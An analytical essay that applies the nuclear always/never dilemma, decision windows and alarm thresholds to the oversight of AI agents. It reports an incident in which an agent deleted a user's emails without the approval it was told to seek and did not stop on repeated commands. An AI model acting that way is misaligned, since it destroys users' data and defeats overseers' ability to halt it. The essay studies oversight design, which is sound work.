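# Positive and negative control in AI oversight when there is little time to decide

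## Two demands on control: always when ordered, never otherwise

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and equipment through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and would order their use. The weapons must work whenever a legitimate authority orders their use, even after an attack has wrecked part of the system, and they must not detonate or launch in any other circumstances. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) treats the conflict between these two requirements as central to the subject and calls it the always/never dilemma.

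The same two demands apply to AI oversight, meaning the people, rules and tools that approve, watch, correct or stop an AI system's actions. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions with little or no human input between them. Its owner wants it to do what it is told and nothing else of consequence. Meeting both demands is harder when there are only minutes or seconds to decide, because the usual way to satisfy "never" is to have somebody check, and checking takes time. Nuclear planners have worked under that pressure for decades, but the system they control is unusual, and some of what they learned does not apply to AI.

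### Positive and negative control

Positive control is the assurance that an action happens when a legitimate authority orders it, and negative control is the assurance that it does not happen by accident, by error or without authority. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, described nuclear forces in these terms, and noted that "negative control" was outside observers' label and not standard military usage. Burr (2010) explains that the U.S. Air Force used "positive control" differently, for a procedure under which airborne bombers turned back unless they received a "go" message.

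The "never" half covers two kinds of failure. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, a study of command systems in India, Pakistan and South Africa, separates safety (no detonation or launch through bad handling or design) from security (no use by people who lack authority). Handling can fail even in an old, well-funded system. In 2007 US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a B-52, flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana and left them unprotected on the runway for about ten hours before anyone noticed. In Arceneaux's account, unauthorised use can happen because an officer defies the chain of command, or because a commander about to lose a battle, who may be otherwise loyal, fires the weapon rather than let the enemy take it.

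Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, distinguish the legal authority to order a weapon's use, which usually belongs to a president or prime minister, from the physical ability to fire it, which belongs to people much lower in the chain of command. The two-person rule divides that ability by requiring at least two people to act together at some link in the chain. These arrangements don't ensure that an order is wise, and Lewis and Tertrais think a completely irrational order might still go through if it came in the middle of a crisis.

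Some safeguards mainly serve one of the two demands. A permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a warhead inert until someone enters the right code, serves negative control. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, used an airborne command post as one of its main safeguards for positive control. An attack might destroy the underground command post in Nebraska but leave many bombers and missiles with nobody to command them. Strategic Air Command (1991), the command's own history of those years, quotes its former commander Thomas Power on the danger: "without communications, all I command is my desk". To guard against this, from 3 February 1961 a specially fitted tanker aircraft was always aloft with a general and a team of controllers who could take over the force. Crews called it Looking Glass because its work mirrored that of the underground post.

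Predelegation is authority to act that a superior grants in advance, under stated conditions. It helps "always" at the direct expense of "never". If field commanders may fire without a call from the capital, an enemy gains much less by destroying the capital. But more people can start a nuclear war, and Feaver told the senators that one of them might do it without authority or in the confusion of battle.

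Arceneaux writes that any effort to make an arsenal more reliable weakens the safeguards against unwanted use, and vice versa. Feaver claims only that measures serving one demand *can* compromise the other, which fits the examples better. Looking Glass made retaliation more certain by keeping central command alive, which if anything reduced the need to hand authority down. American warheads also carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude change of a real delivery. These sensors keep a bomb that falls off a trolley from exploding, and as long as they work, it is hard to see how they reduce readiness. Money and engineering can therefore improve both kinds of control to some extent. Past that point, improving one does weaken the other, and a shortage of time makes this a serious problem. A five-minute check does little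 harm when a decision can wait a day, but it makes the response too late when the decision can wait only four minutes.

### Who holds the ability, and when

Older work, including Feaver's, sorted command systems into two types. Under assertive command, political leaders tightly control both weapons and decisions, while under delegative command, officers in the field have usable weapons and the latitude to use them. Arceneaux objects that this classification is static. Someone in uniform has to fire the weapon, so every state must give the military the ability to do so at some point, and the useful question is when. Narang (2019) makes the same argument in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* ("NC3" stands for nuclear command, control and communications).

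In Arceneaux's revised scheme, delegative command gives forces the ability to use nuclear weapons even in peacetime. Warheads are kept assembled on missiles or aircraft with few technical locks, so there is a constant danger of accident or unauthorised use. Assertive command withholds that ability until late in a crisis, typically by storing warheads apart from missiles and fitting locks. Its weakness is decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off before they can order anything. Conditional command resembles assertive command in peacetime but gives forces the ability early in a crisis. Narang, who notes that the evidence comes from open sources, places the Cold War United States among the states that delegate in peacetime, Pakistan and North Korea probably among those that delegate early in a crisis, and China among those that wait longest.

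The nuclear literature is wary of conditional command, although it sounds like a sensible compromise. An adversary may take the assembly of warheads for preparations to attack, and political oversight weakens just as events speed up and people are least sure what is going on. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that early handover makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side formally crosses a declared red line. Narang points out that crews in such a state would first handle live weapons at the height of a war, with little practice. An AI equivalent would require tight approval on ordinary days and allow wide latitude when something goes wrong and there is no time to ask. The risk of an adversary misreading preparations has no obvious counterpart in most AI oversight. The lack of practice does, because an AI system that gets its widest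 powers only in emergencies would use them in the conditions its overseers have rehearsed least.

Peacetime procedures favour negative control, and a crisis pushes forces towards positive control. Leaders cannot fully plan this shift either. Steinbruner thought formal alert plans governed only part of it, and the rest would come from scattered commanders responding to their own circumstances. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy ran extensive operations against Soviet submarines under its own standing rules, and the committee managing the crisis for the president did not know about them in advance.

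How long a state can wait also depends on its launch policy. Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands (in the stricter usage, on evidence from one type of sensor). Launch under attack means launching while an attack is under way, on stronger evidence, such as reports from two independent types of sensor. Riding out means absorbing an attack before deciding whether to retaliate. *Nuclear Operations* (1998), a U.S. Air Force doctrine manual, describes the tradeoff. Waiting until weapons have struck leaves more time to think and makes a launch on false indications unlikely, but it sacrifices some forces and perhaps the means of sending orders. Launching on warning saves the forces but risks a launch in error.

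### Hardware, procedure and people

Feaver sorts the means of control into layers. Hardware is the technology, such as the lock on the warhead. "Software" is his term for rules and procedures, such as who holds the codes and who may pass them on, not for computer code. "Wetware" is the people, their reliability and the relations between soldiers and politicians. He holds that procedure trumps hardware and that people trump procedure. He says past reviews of the American system found trouble with procedures and people more often than with equipment, but he does not conclude that people should be removed. For decades engineers could have built a launch system with no humans in it, and every generation of leaders thought that foolhardy, because the people who bring risk into the system also catch its errors.

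Much of the trouble that reviewers found came from senior commanders tightening restrictions until their subordinates could hardly do their work. The subordinates then found ways around the restrictions, and the commanders either never heard of these workarounds or did not understand how they had changed the system. Because of this "paradox of control", a strict rule that people evade can leave a system less predictable than a looser rule that they follow.

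Something like it may be happening with coding agents, where users click through permission checks and many later switch them off. The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and asks its user's permission for many of its steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions between people and agents. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on Anthropic's figures, reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. It also reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%.

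The parallel is loose, though, because automatic approval is a setting that Anthropic offers and can count, whereas the people in charge could not see the nuclear workarounds. Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as growing trust. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, which people who had simply stopped paying attention would not do. A 93% approval rate is consistent with both careless users and an agent that mostly asks about harmless things.

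### Two actions to control: the AI's and the overseer's

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves, whereas with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person intervenes. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the ordinary case in software work as a supervisor who is "able to interrupt, but mostly not involved", which puts the human on the loop. Protection then comes from a stop command that works, rather than from the machine's inability to act without approval. The stop command must therefore meet both demands itself, always stopping the machine when ordered and never otherwise, so it needs its own table.

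Take the AI's own consequential action first, with the deletion of emails as the example.

| | The AI acts | The AI does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone with authority has ordered the action** | Right: the owner wants the old emails gone, and they go | Positive control fails: the agent stalls, refuses or loses the order |
| **Nobody with authority has ordered it** | Negative control fails: the agent deletes emails without permission | Right: the emails stay |

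For the overseer's stop command the outcomes look like this.

| | The system stops | The system keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **A stop is necessary and the overseer orders it** | Right: the damage ends there | Positive control of the stop fails: the command does not arrive, or has no effect |
| **No stop is necessary and no overseer orders one** | Negative control of the stop fails: a faulty alarm, a stray click or an intruder halts useful work | Right: the work goes on |

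Neither table covers bad judgement. An overseer may not notice that a stop is necessary, or may order a pointless one, in which case perfect control only makes the unneeded stop more certain.

An incident from February 2026 belongs in a failure cell of each table. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and told it to seek approval before acting. It set about deleting emails without approval. Repeated commands to stop had no effect, and Yue had to end the program at the computer running it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported attempt to delete them. In either version, negative control failed when the agent acted without approval,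 and positive control failed when it did not stop on command. A lock on the delete function would have prevented the first failure but would not have fixed the stop command, which Yue might have needed on another day for some other action.

The two tables are related. An agent designed to halt at the slightest suspicion will take fewer unauthorised actions but halt needlessly more often. If the designer then applies the two-person rule to the stop command, needless halts become rarer, but necessary ones are delayed while the second person reads the message.

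### The safe state

Which of these errors to prefer depends on the system's safe state, meaning the condition in which people can leave it with little harm while they decide. A missile in peacetime can sit in its silo, which is an excellent safe state. If a communications line fails or an order looks odd, the crew does nothing, and the delay does no harm.

Even for missiles, doing nothing is a suitable default only under some conditions, and in war it can be a failure. In Arceneaux's terms, a force fails safe if its designers intended it not to launch once command broke down. It fails impotent if its leaders meant to launch and the breakdown prevented them, and it fails deadly if operators who have lost contact default to using the weapons. The first two look the same from outside because no missile is launched. Feaver argues that failing impotent does harm mostly beforehand, because an adversary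 who expects it has a powerful reason to strike first and early. Steinbruner similarly argued that keeping peacetime negative control unaltered in a severe crisis would expose a country to defeat through the destruction of its central command.

Many AI agents have a safe state about as good as the silo. A coding agent that pauses delays its user by some minutes. Halting is more dangerous for an AI system that adjusts ventilators and drug infusions in a hospital, or matches generation to demand on a power grid, because the patients still need air and the demand still changes with nobody at the controls. An automatic stop on a doubtful alarm could then do more harm than the fault that triggered it. The better default is to hand control to staff or to a simpler controller that keeps things steady, but this is possible only if somebody has built the handover and kept it staffed. An agent moving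 a company's records from one database to another is an intermediate case, since stopping halfway may leave the records in worse order than finishing the job or never starting it.

The default also has to be safe when a message is lost. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction during context compaction, the step in which agent software condenses a long working history to fit the model's limits. The restriction held only while its text remained, so the agent carried on without it. A warhead lock has the opposite default, because a missing code leaves the weapon inert. Carrying on was a poor default for an inbox, where leaving the emails alone would have done almost no harm.

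### Where the nuclear comparison fails

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so almost nobody in a nuclear command system will ever receive the order it exists to carry. AI agents, by contrast, act constantly. Darwin's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, a software vendor's summary of the Anthropic study, reports that 73% of the actions Anthropic looked at appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. The example given of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is far less serious than a nuclear launch, but at that rate a million actions include 8,000 that nobody can take back. A state can protect a single decision with codes, officers and a second key, but no organisation can do that for every step of every agent, and the nuclear record offers little help in choosing which steps should get that protection.

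Frequent use also makes a control system easier to test. Narang observes that a state which waits until deep in a war to hand over its weapons cannot fully test the arrangement before that war comes. The operator of a fleet of agents can count errors every week, send real stop commands as a drill and adjust the system based on the results.

Nuclear planners stress "always" largely because they face an enemy. Steinbruner estimated in 1986 that between 1 and 5 per cent of either superpower's arsenal would be enough to disable the other's command system, so planners had to assume that their leaders might be gone early in a war. Most AI overseers face no comparable threat. When an agent fails to carry out an order, the result is usually lost money or delay, so the risk of decapitation is a much weaker reason to grant authority in advance. It is a stronger reason in areas such as cyber defence,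 where an attacker gains from every minute the defender cannot act.

The hardest difference to allow for is that a warhead is passive, whereas an AI agent constantly interprets its orders and may be able to look for another route when a lock blocks the first one. An agent therefore fits awkwardly into Feaver's layers, because it is a piece of technology but does the job of the subordinate who receives an order, works out what it means and carries it out. It is probably closer to the officer who holds a delegated weapon than to the weapon itself. If so, the paradox of control could apply to the agent as well as to its users.

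Military officers, however, may question or refuse an order, and overseers can't assume that an AI system will do the same. The American military trains them to refuse illegal orders. Lewis and Tertrais report that at least one US submarine captain has indicated he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime. Digital Watch reports that as tasks grow more complex, Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Overseers would still have to measure whether each system pauses at the moments that matter, because they can't infer this from evidence about submarine captains.

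## How much time there is to decide

How carefully people can check an alarm depends on how long they have, and in an emergency most of the time goes on other things. Sensors have to pick up the threat, the report has to reach someone with authority, and the response takes time to carry out. The decision window is the time from the first sign of a problem to the moment after which a decision no longer helps. Review time is what remains of it for human judgement:

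*review time = decision window − (detection + confirmation + communication + transmission and execution of the order)*

Detection ends when a sensor reports something, and confirmation ends when a second, independent source corroborates the report. Communication includes every step in getting that report to the person who decides. In a missile attack, the window closes when the warheads land. Crews must have carried out any order to launch the threatened missiles by then, so execution also uses up part of the window. Adding up the terms assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If two steps happen at the same time, the total includes only the longer one.

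### Thirty minutes and twelve minutes

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) worked through the timing for the United States. Barbara Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, wrote it as her master's thesis after a run of false alarms at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. She compared an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Soviet territory with a missile fired from a submarine about 1,000 miles off the American coast.

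Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motor and flag a possible launch within 30 seconds. Working out where the missile started and which way it is heading takes another minute and a half. The warning system then takes about half a minute to classify the launch as a threat or not. Radar provides confirmation by tracking the missile itself rather than its heat, so a natural event that triggers a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to trigger one in the other. Radar contact takes a further three to seven minutes, depending on the missile's path. The commander of NORAD takes perhaps half a minute to report high or low confidence in the warning. After the president decides, it takes at least three minutes for staff to encode the order and for crews to decode it, check it and fire the missiles.

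| Minutes | ICBM, early radar contact | ICBM, late radar contact | Submarine missile, early radar contact | Submarine missile, late radar contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision window (flight time) | 30 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Detection by satellite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation by the warning system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confirmation by radar | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| NORAD's assessment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
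| Transmission and execution | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Review time** | **21** | **17** | **3** | **−1** |

A review time of minus one means the president gets a confirmed warning one minute after the last useful moment to give an order. Marsh enters such cases as zero, but the size of the shortfall matters because someone would have to cut that much time from the other steps. She also thought three minutes was too optimistic for execution, since nobody had done it outside an exercise, and suggested six to allow for "shock, confusion, dismay, denial". That leaves 14 to 18 minutes of review time for the ICBM and none for the submarine missile, even with early radar contact.

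The sensors have changed since 1985, but the time left to decide has barely changed. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes satellites that report almost at once and radar that picks up an ICBM about ten minutes after launch. A command centre can send the president's order in one minute, and missiles can leave their silos two minutes after that. Counting from radar detection, these steps use thirteen minutes of a thirty-minute flight and leave seventeen to decide, the same as in Marsh's late-radar case.

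### Why the published figures disagree

Estimates of how long an American president would have to decide vary widely. *Launch Under Attack*, a War on the Rocks article by Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT, gives at most 20 minutes for land-based missiles and possibly none for submarine-launched missiles. The Japan Times (2017) reports a limit of ten minutes from Bruce Blair, a disarmament specialist and former launch officer, and Knight-Boyle likewise reports expert estimates of less than ten. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, gives two or three minutes at best.

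Part of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of missile, but more of it probably comes from how much time each writer subtracts for the steps people must complete before the president can start to think. Marsh's full model includes three conferences, the first among duty officers at the command posts, the second with senior commanders, and the third with the president. She allowed about a minute for each and assumed the first two would take place while the radar was still searching, so they hardly changed her totals. She also assumed the president would be ready to join. The Japan Times describes a president asleep at three in the morning while an officer fetches the case with the launch codes. Somebody has to wake the president, set up a secure line and explain the options. If all this takes seven of the seventeen minutes, the president has ten left, which is Blair's figure,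 and if it takes fourteen or fifteen, the president has the two or three that NTI gives.

Estimates also depend on where the count starts. In a piece on taking missiles off alert, NTI deducts only the time needed to launch, which is two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. This leaves a maximum of 28 minutes for ICBMs and 18 for submarine missiles. That doesn't contradict NTI's other figure, because the longer span has to cover every step from the first satellite report to the president's order. Marsh's "three to seven minutes" is the wait for the second sensor, not an estimate of the president's time.

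All these figures are guesses about something no president has ever had to do. The physical parts of the estimates are fairly certain, but the time frightened people need to find, brief and understand one another is not. Emergency plans should therefore assume a wide range for that time.

### An AI agent about to do something irreversible

The same sum works for an AI agent, here with invented numbers. Suppose a company's agent is cleaning up the company's storage, and the last step permanently deletes the backups. The first sign of trouble is a line in the agent's log that lists the backup folder among the files to remove. One monitoring program reads the log every minute. A second program takes a minute and a half to check whether the folder is still in use. An alert then goes to an engineer, who normally needs three minutes to reach a keyboard and open the log. A stop command takes half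 a minute to work.

| Seconds (illustrative) | Slow agent | Slow agent, engineer hard to reach | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision window | 600 | 600 | 180 |
| Detection | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Confirmation | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Communication | 180 | 480 | 180 |
| Transmission and execution of the stop | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Review time** | **240** | **−60** | **−180** |

Review time is negative whenever the window is shorter than the other steps combined, which take six minutes at the engineer's normal response time. A cleverer or more alert engineer would not help against the fast agent, because the backups are gone before the log is open. The company has to shorten one of the other steps or lengthen the window.

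The middle column is easier to misjudge. Someone who designed the system around typical times would believe it had four minutes to spare, which would be true until the engineer slept through the first call. The time available in Marsh's submarine case also varies, from three minutes to less than zero, depending on the missile's path. Even a positive amount of review time may not be enough, since few people could read an unfamiliar log in twenty seconds.

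The president has to decide before the missile lands, but an agent can be built to wait for an engineer's approval. If the software holds the purge until a person approves it, the engineer has as long to decide as the company can tolerate the delay. A deadline like the president's therefore applies mainly to agents that run with a human on the loop, and to jobs where waiting itself does harm, such as fending off an intruder who is already copying files.

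### Trading evidence for time

A president can gain time by settling for weaker evidence, as in launch on warning, which skips the wait for radar. With Marsh's other figures unchanged, that would raise review time to 24 minutes for the ICBM and to six for the submarine missile. Skipping radar is most tempting against submarine missiles, because confirmation uses up most or all of the time. Marsh thought a president might have to act on a low-confidence warning if radar had not confirmed the launch within nine minutes. But without radar confirmation, one faulty sensor could start a war. She estimated that a single kind of sensor would produce roughly one serious false alarm a year, while two kinds would produce one at the same time only once in many thousands of years, provided that they fail independently.

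With launch under attack, a president waits for the second sensor, even though this leaves less time for review. But Montoya and Kemp point out that satellites and radar can both detect an incoming missile without showing whether it carries an armed warhead. Russia has run flight tests from Dombarovsky, which also houses some of its silo-based missiles, so a missile launched from there by accident might be unarmed.

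Riding out an attack extends the time to decide past impact, until the surviving forces, or the people who command them, can no longer respond. For submarines at sea, that may be a long time. The evidence is also much better, since a nuclear detonation is hard to mistake for a computer fault. The drawback, as described in the Air Force manual, is the loss of some forces and perhaps of communications.

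Even a short delay can produce evidence. Marsh noted that if the warning system predicts an impact in ten minutes and none has occurred after fifteen, there was probably no launch. If the officers can wait that long, they may not need difficult analysis to settle the question.

The labels for these policies are used inconsistently. Montoya and Kemp think "launch on warning" is the better description of American policy, even though that policy requires two kinds of sensor, because the decision would still rest on electronic warnings. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), another FAS report, uses "launch under attack" for waiting until the first nuclear detonations, which is much closer to riding out an attack. Two people who argue about "launch under attack" may therefore disagree less or more than they think. Hays adds that Washington deliberately leaves unclear which option it would choose.

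An overseer of AI agents has similar choices. A company can halt an agent on one monitor's flag, wait until a second monitor of a different kind agrees, or let the step go ahead and repair the damage. In the nuclear case the fast response is the catastrophe, but stopping most agents loses only a few minutes' work. It is therefore often sensible to stop an agent on a single doubtful signal, even though launching missiles on one would be reckless. Stopping an agent on such a signal also becomes reckless if the stop itself is dangerous, as with the hospital and power-grid systems discussed earlier. If the company lets the step go ahead, how well it can repair the damage depends on its backups.

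### Whether land-based missiles need a prompt launch

Most of the time pressure comes from land-based missiles. Bombers can take off on a warning and come back if it proves false, and submarines at sea are hard to find. Silos are fixed targets, and a missile cannot return once launched. Knight-Boyle argues that this vulnerability encourages a use-it-or-lose-it attitude that may push a president towards launching. If enough missiles would survive an attack in their silos, the president would be under much less pressure to decide before impact.

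Supporters of prompt launch want insurance against a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack that destroys the silo force. According to Montoya and Kemp, supporters also argue that new technology may one day expose submarines, which would make the silos more important. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review took a position between the two camps. It kept the ability to launch under attack but denied that the United States relies on it for a credible response.

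Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silos to estimate how many missiles would survive. They modelled attacks with one, two and three warheads per silo, and then with every ballistic missile Russia had deployed, running each 10,000 times. They favoured the attacker by assuming that no Russian missile failed and that no explosion disrupted the warheads arriving after it. The smallest attack left about 205 missiles and the largest about 102. The United States would also have roughly a thousand warheads on submarines and hundreds more for bombers.

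They also argue that the silo force might have at least as many weapons per target after such an attack as before it. Before the attack, the United States would want to hit 126 Russian silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. With two warheads for each aim point and two aim points for each base, that takes 252 warheads for the silos and 48 for the bases. This leaves 100 of the 400 single-warhead American missiles for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, the silos and missile bases are no longer worth hitting, because Russia has already fired what was in them. The 102 surviving American missiles can then cover the targets assigned to those 100.

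The counting works best for an all-out attack. If Russia used only part of its force, some of its silos would still hold missiles, and the surviving American forces would have more targets to hit. If it kept its bombers back, their bases would also remain targets. Both points weaken the claim that nothing would be lost, though they don't support the claim that the silo force would be wiped out.

Command is a more serious problem, because surviving missiles are useless unless someone can order them to fire. Steinbruner's estimate of how little it would take to disable a superpower's command system is decades old, but the simulations cover only the missiles, not the command links to them. The United States still has command aircraft like Looking Glass, and Knight-Boyle describes one type that can launch the silo missiles itself if the ground crews are out of action. Outsiders can't easily judge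 how well that would work under a full attack.

The limits on Russia's arsenal have also ended. Gebara (2026), an American Air Force general, told Congress that New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, had expired in February 2026. Montoya and Kemp used earlier Russian deployments, and Russia could now add warheads. In their results, going from one warhead per silo to three or four only halved the survivors, so extra warheads might help an attacker less than one would expect, and greater accuracy might matter more.

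Montoya and Kemp's best argument does not depend on exact numbers. They think that if the attack is real, the United States will retaliate whether or not it launches early, and that launching early will not reduce the number of warheads that land on it. The option to launch early therefore changes the outcome mainly when the warning is false. Three former heads of the American nuclear force have called for dropping the option. The United States could restore it if Russian weapons or submarine-hunting improved enough to threaten the whole American force.

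Dropping prompt launch would not remove time pressure altogether. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president longer to decide. Chambers, Warden and colleagues, who carried it out, describe two worries, one about launching on a false warning and the other about pressure to respond quickly after an enemy has used nuclear weapons. Riding out an attack before responding deals with the first but does little for the second. Even so, the case for prompt launch looks weak as long as submarines stay hidden and some way of giving orders survives. A country that can still retaliate after losing part of its force does not have to decide in ten minutes, and neither does a company with good backups.

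### Whether AI adds minutes or removes them

AI could change every term in the formula. It can speed up detection the least, since satellites already report a launch almost at once, but it may do more to improve the quality of the report. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a heat signature with those of past launches or detect a faulty sensor. If such software filtered out a false alarm before it reached the president, the president would not have to spend time judging it.

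Advocates hope AI will save time in confirming an attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect it to combine data from different sensors, reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. Hays thinks clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences with more people. In Marsh's timeline, though, the warning system's evaluation and NORAD's assessment together take about a minute. The long wait is for the missile to come within a radar's view. Faster software cannot shorten that wait, but extra sensors in other places might. AI might also make a single satellite report so convincing that officers stop waiting for the radar, but the country would then have slipped into launch on warning without deciding to. Hays similarly warns that automation could speed up the response by bypassing the sensors meant to corroborate the first report.

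Military commanders see gains from AI in communication and planning. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers. One of them, Major General Ty Neuman, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a launch order when an enemy may have compromised some channels. This would save little time in good conditions, because Knight-Boyle's figure for sending the order is already one minute. In a damaged network, the choice of route could determine whether the order arrives at all, so the gain is mainly in positive control.

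General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said he would rather come back to a president with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. That speed would help in a crisis that builds over days. During a missile attack, the president would mostly choose from options that planners had prepared long before. New plans also go through legal review, as Knight-Boyle describes, and faster software alone would not shorten that review.

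Execution has the least time to spare, and some of its delay is deliberate. Hays notes that the coded locks on warheads slow the process so that people have a last chance to intervene. Cutting that delay would add seconds to the review but remove a safeguard that comes after it.

These savings might total a minute or two in an ICBM attack, perhaps more if AI shortened the conferences. The possible losses are larger because they would shrink the window for deciding. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries about AI that could reliably find mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines, the forces that make it possible to ride out an attack before responding. A government that no longer trusted them to survive would again have only minutes to decide, and might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general,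 concludes that the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement, probably outweigh the benefits.

That conclusion depends on the loss of hidden forces, which has not happened. Montoya and Kemp saw no evidence that submarines were becoming vulnerable, and finding one submarine once is much easier than tracking a whole fleet continuously. But losing hidden forces could shorten the time to decide by hours or days, far more than the minute or two that better processing can win back.

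Faster opponents could also shorten the time to decide. Hays describes rival command systems, each partly automated, reacting to one another in loops that leave people less time to step in. Some newer weapons shorten that time without any AI. Montoya and Kemp note that current sensors cannot detect cruise missiles and hypersonic vehicles, so the first sign of an attack may come late or not at all. These pressures make it easy to understand Neuman's view that the United States will lose if it fails to think about AI. But if both sides reason this way, the time each side saves will leave the other less time to decide.

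AI output also has to be checked, a step that Marsh's formula lacks. If a model has merged the sensor data into one assessment, a careful president or general would want to know what went into it and how often the model has been wrong. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask, and that leaders may not know that AI shaped what they are reading. If the software saves two minutes but a proper check of its output takes three, review time falls by one minute. If everyone skips the check, they gain two minutes but have no means of testing the conclusion they are reviewing. Agahi adds that software may be good at spotting a launch and still lack the political context needed to judge whether it is an attack.

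Analysts disagree about how far any of this has gone. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that work to integrate advanced AI was already under way. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system, though he thought it was almost certain to reach neighbouring systems. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as cybersecurity for the command network. The three accounts are fairly consistent if "integration" covers everything from network defence to advice for the president.

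The dispute over time is partly about whether commanders should use the minutes saved to discuss a decision longer or to act sooner. Hays puts resilience ahead of speed and wants systems that leave people time to deliberate. Admiral Correll, Cotton's successor, talked of turning a data advantage into a "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. The phrase could mean better decisions or quicker ones.

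Nobody in this debate proposes to let a machine decide on a launch. Gebara told the 2025 panel that the human making the decision would always be the president, and Scharre and Depp welcomed the November 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. But a promise that a human will decide does not set a minimum time for deciding, so a government could keep it even if the president had only a few seconds of the half-hour.

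## Setting the alarm threshold when time is short

A president who acts without waiting for radar gains a few minutes but is less certain that the threat is real. Whether that is a good trade depends on how sure the president needs to be, which depends on how much harm each of two errors would do. One is acting on a false alarm, where the system reports a threat that doesn't exist. The other is a missed event, where a real threat goes unanswered. Marsh wrote that making one of these errors less likely always makes the other more likely. That is true when the evidence is fixed and the president can only choose how much of it to require before acting. A second sensor or a few more minutes can make both errors less likely, while a shortage of time makes both more likely.

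### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. Acting is a mistake only if the threat is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of acting on a false alarm. Holding back is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is *p* × C_missed, where C_missed is the cost of a missed event. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_missed, which rearranges to:

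*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a false alarm and a missed problem are equally bad, the threshold is a probability of one half. The worse a false alarm is by comparison, the closer the threshold gets to certainty.

Suppose that launching on a false warning is 100 times worse than failing to launch before a real attack lands. The president should then launch only if the probability of an attack is above 100/101, or about 0.99. Suppose also that the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, and that the sensors are 10,000 times as likely to give this reading during an attack as at any other time. By Bayes's rule, we multiply the prior odds (1 to 999) by 10,000, which gives odds of about 10 to 1, or a probability of 0.91. About one such alarm in eleven would be false, so the president should not launch. Reaching 0.99 would take evidence about 100,000 times as likely during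 an attack as at any other time. A second sensor could supply the missing factor of ten even if it were fairly crude, provided that its errors were independent of the first sensor's.

The ratio of 100 is invented, and much of the argument over prompt launch is about what it should be. C_missed is only what the country loses by responding later and with fewer missiles, since the attack lands whether or not the president launches early. If enough weapons would survive, as argued in War on the Rocks, this loss is small and the threshold should be even closer to 1. Someone who expects the attack to destroy the means of giving orders would set the threshold lower. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is 0.91, which the alarm in the example almost exactly meets.

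For most AI agents, by contrast, a missed disaster does far more harm than a needless pause. If a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a missed disaster does 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. An operator should therefore pause the agent even when it is 99% likely that nothing is wrong. If a pause is itself risky, as it might be with hospital equipment, and does 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 0.09.

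### Rare threats and frequent alarms

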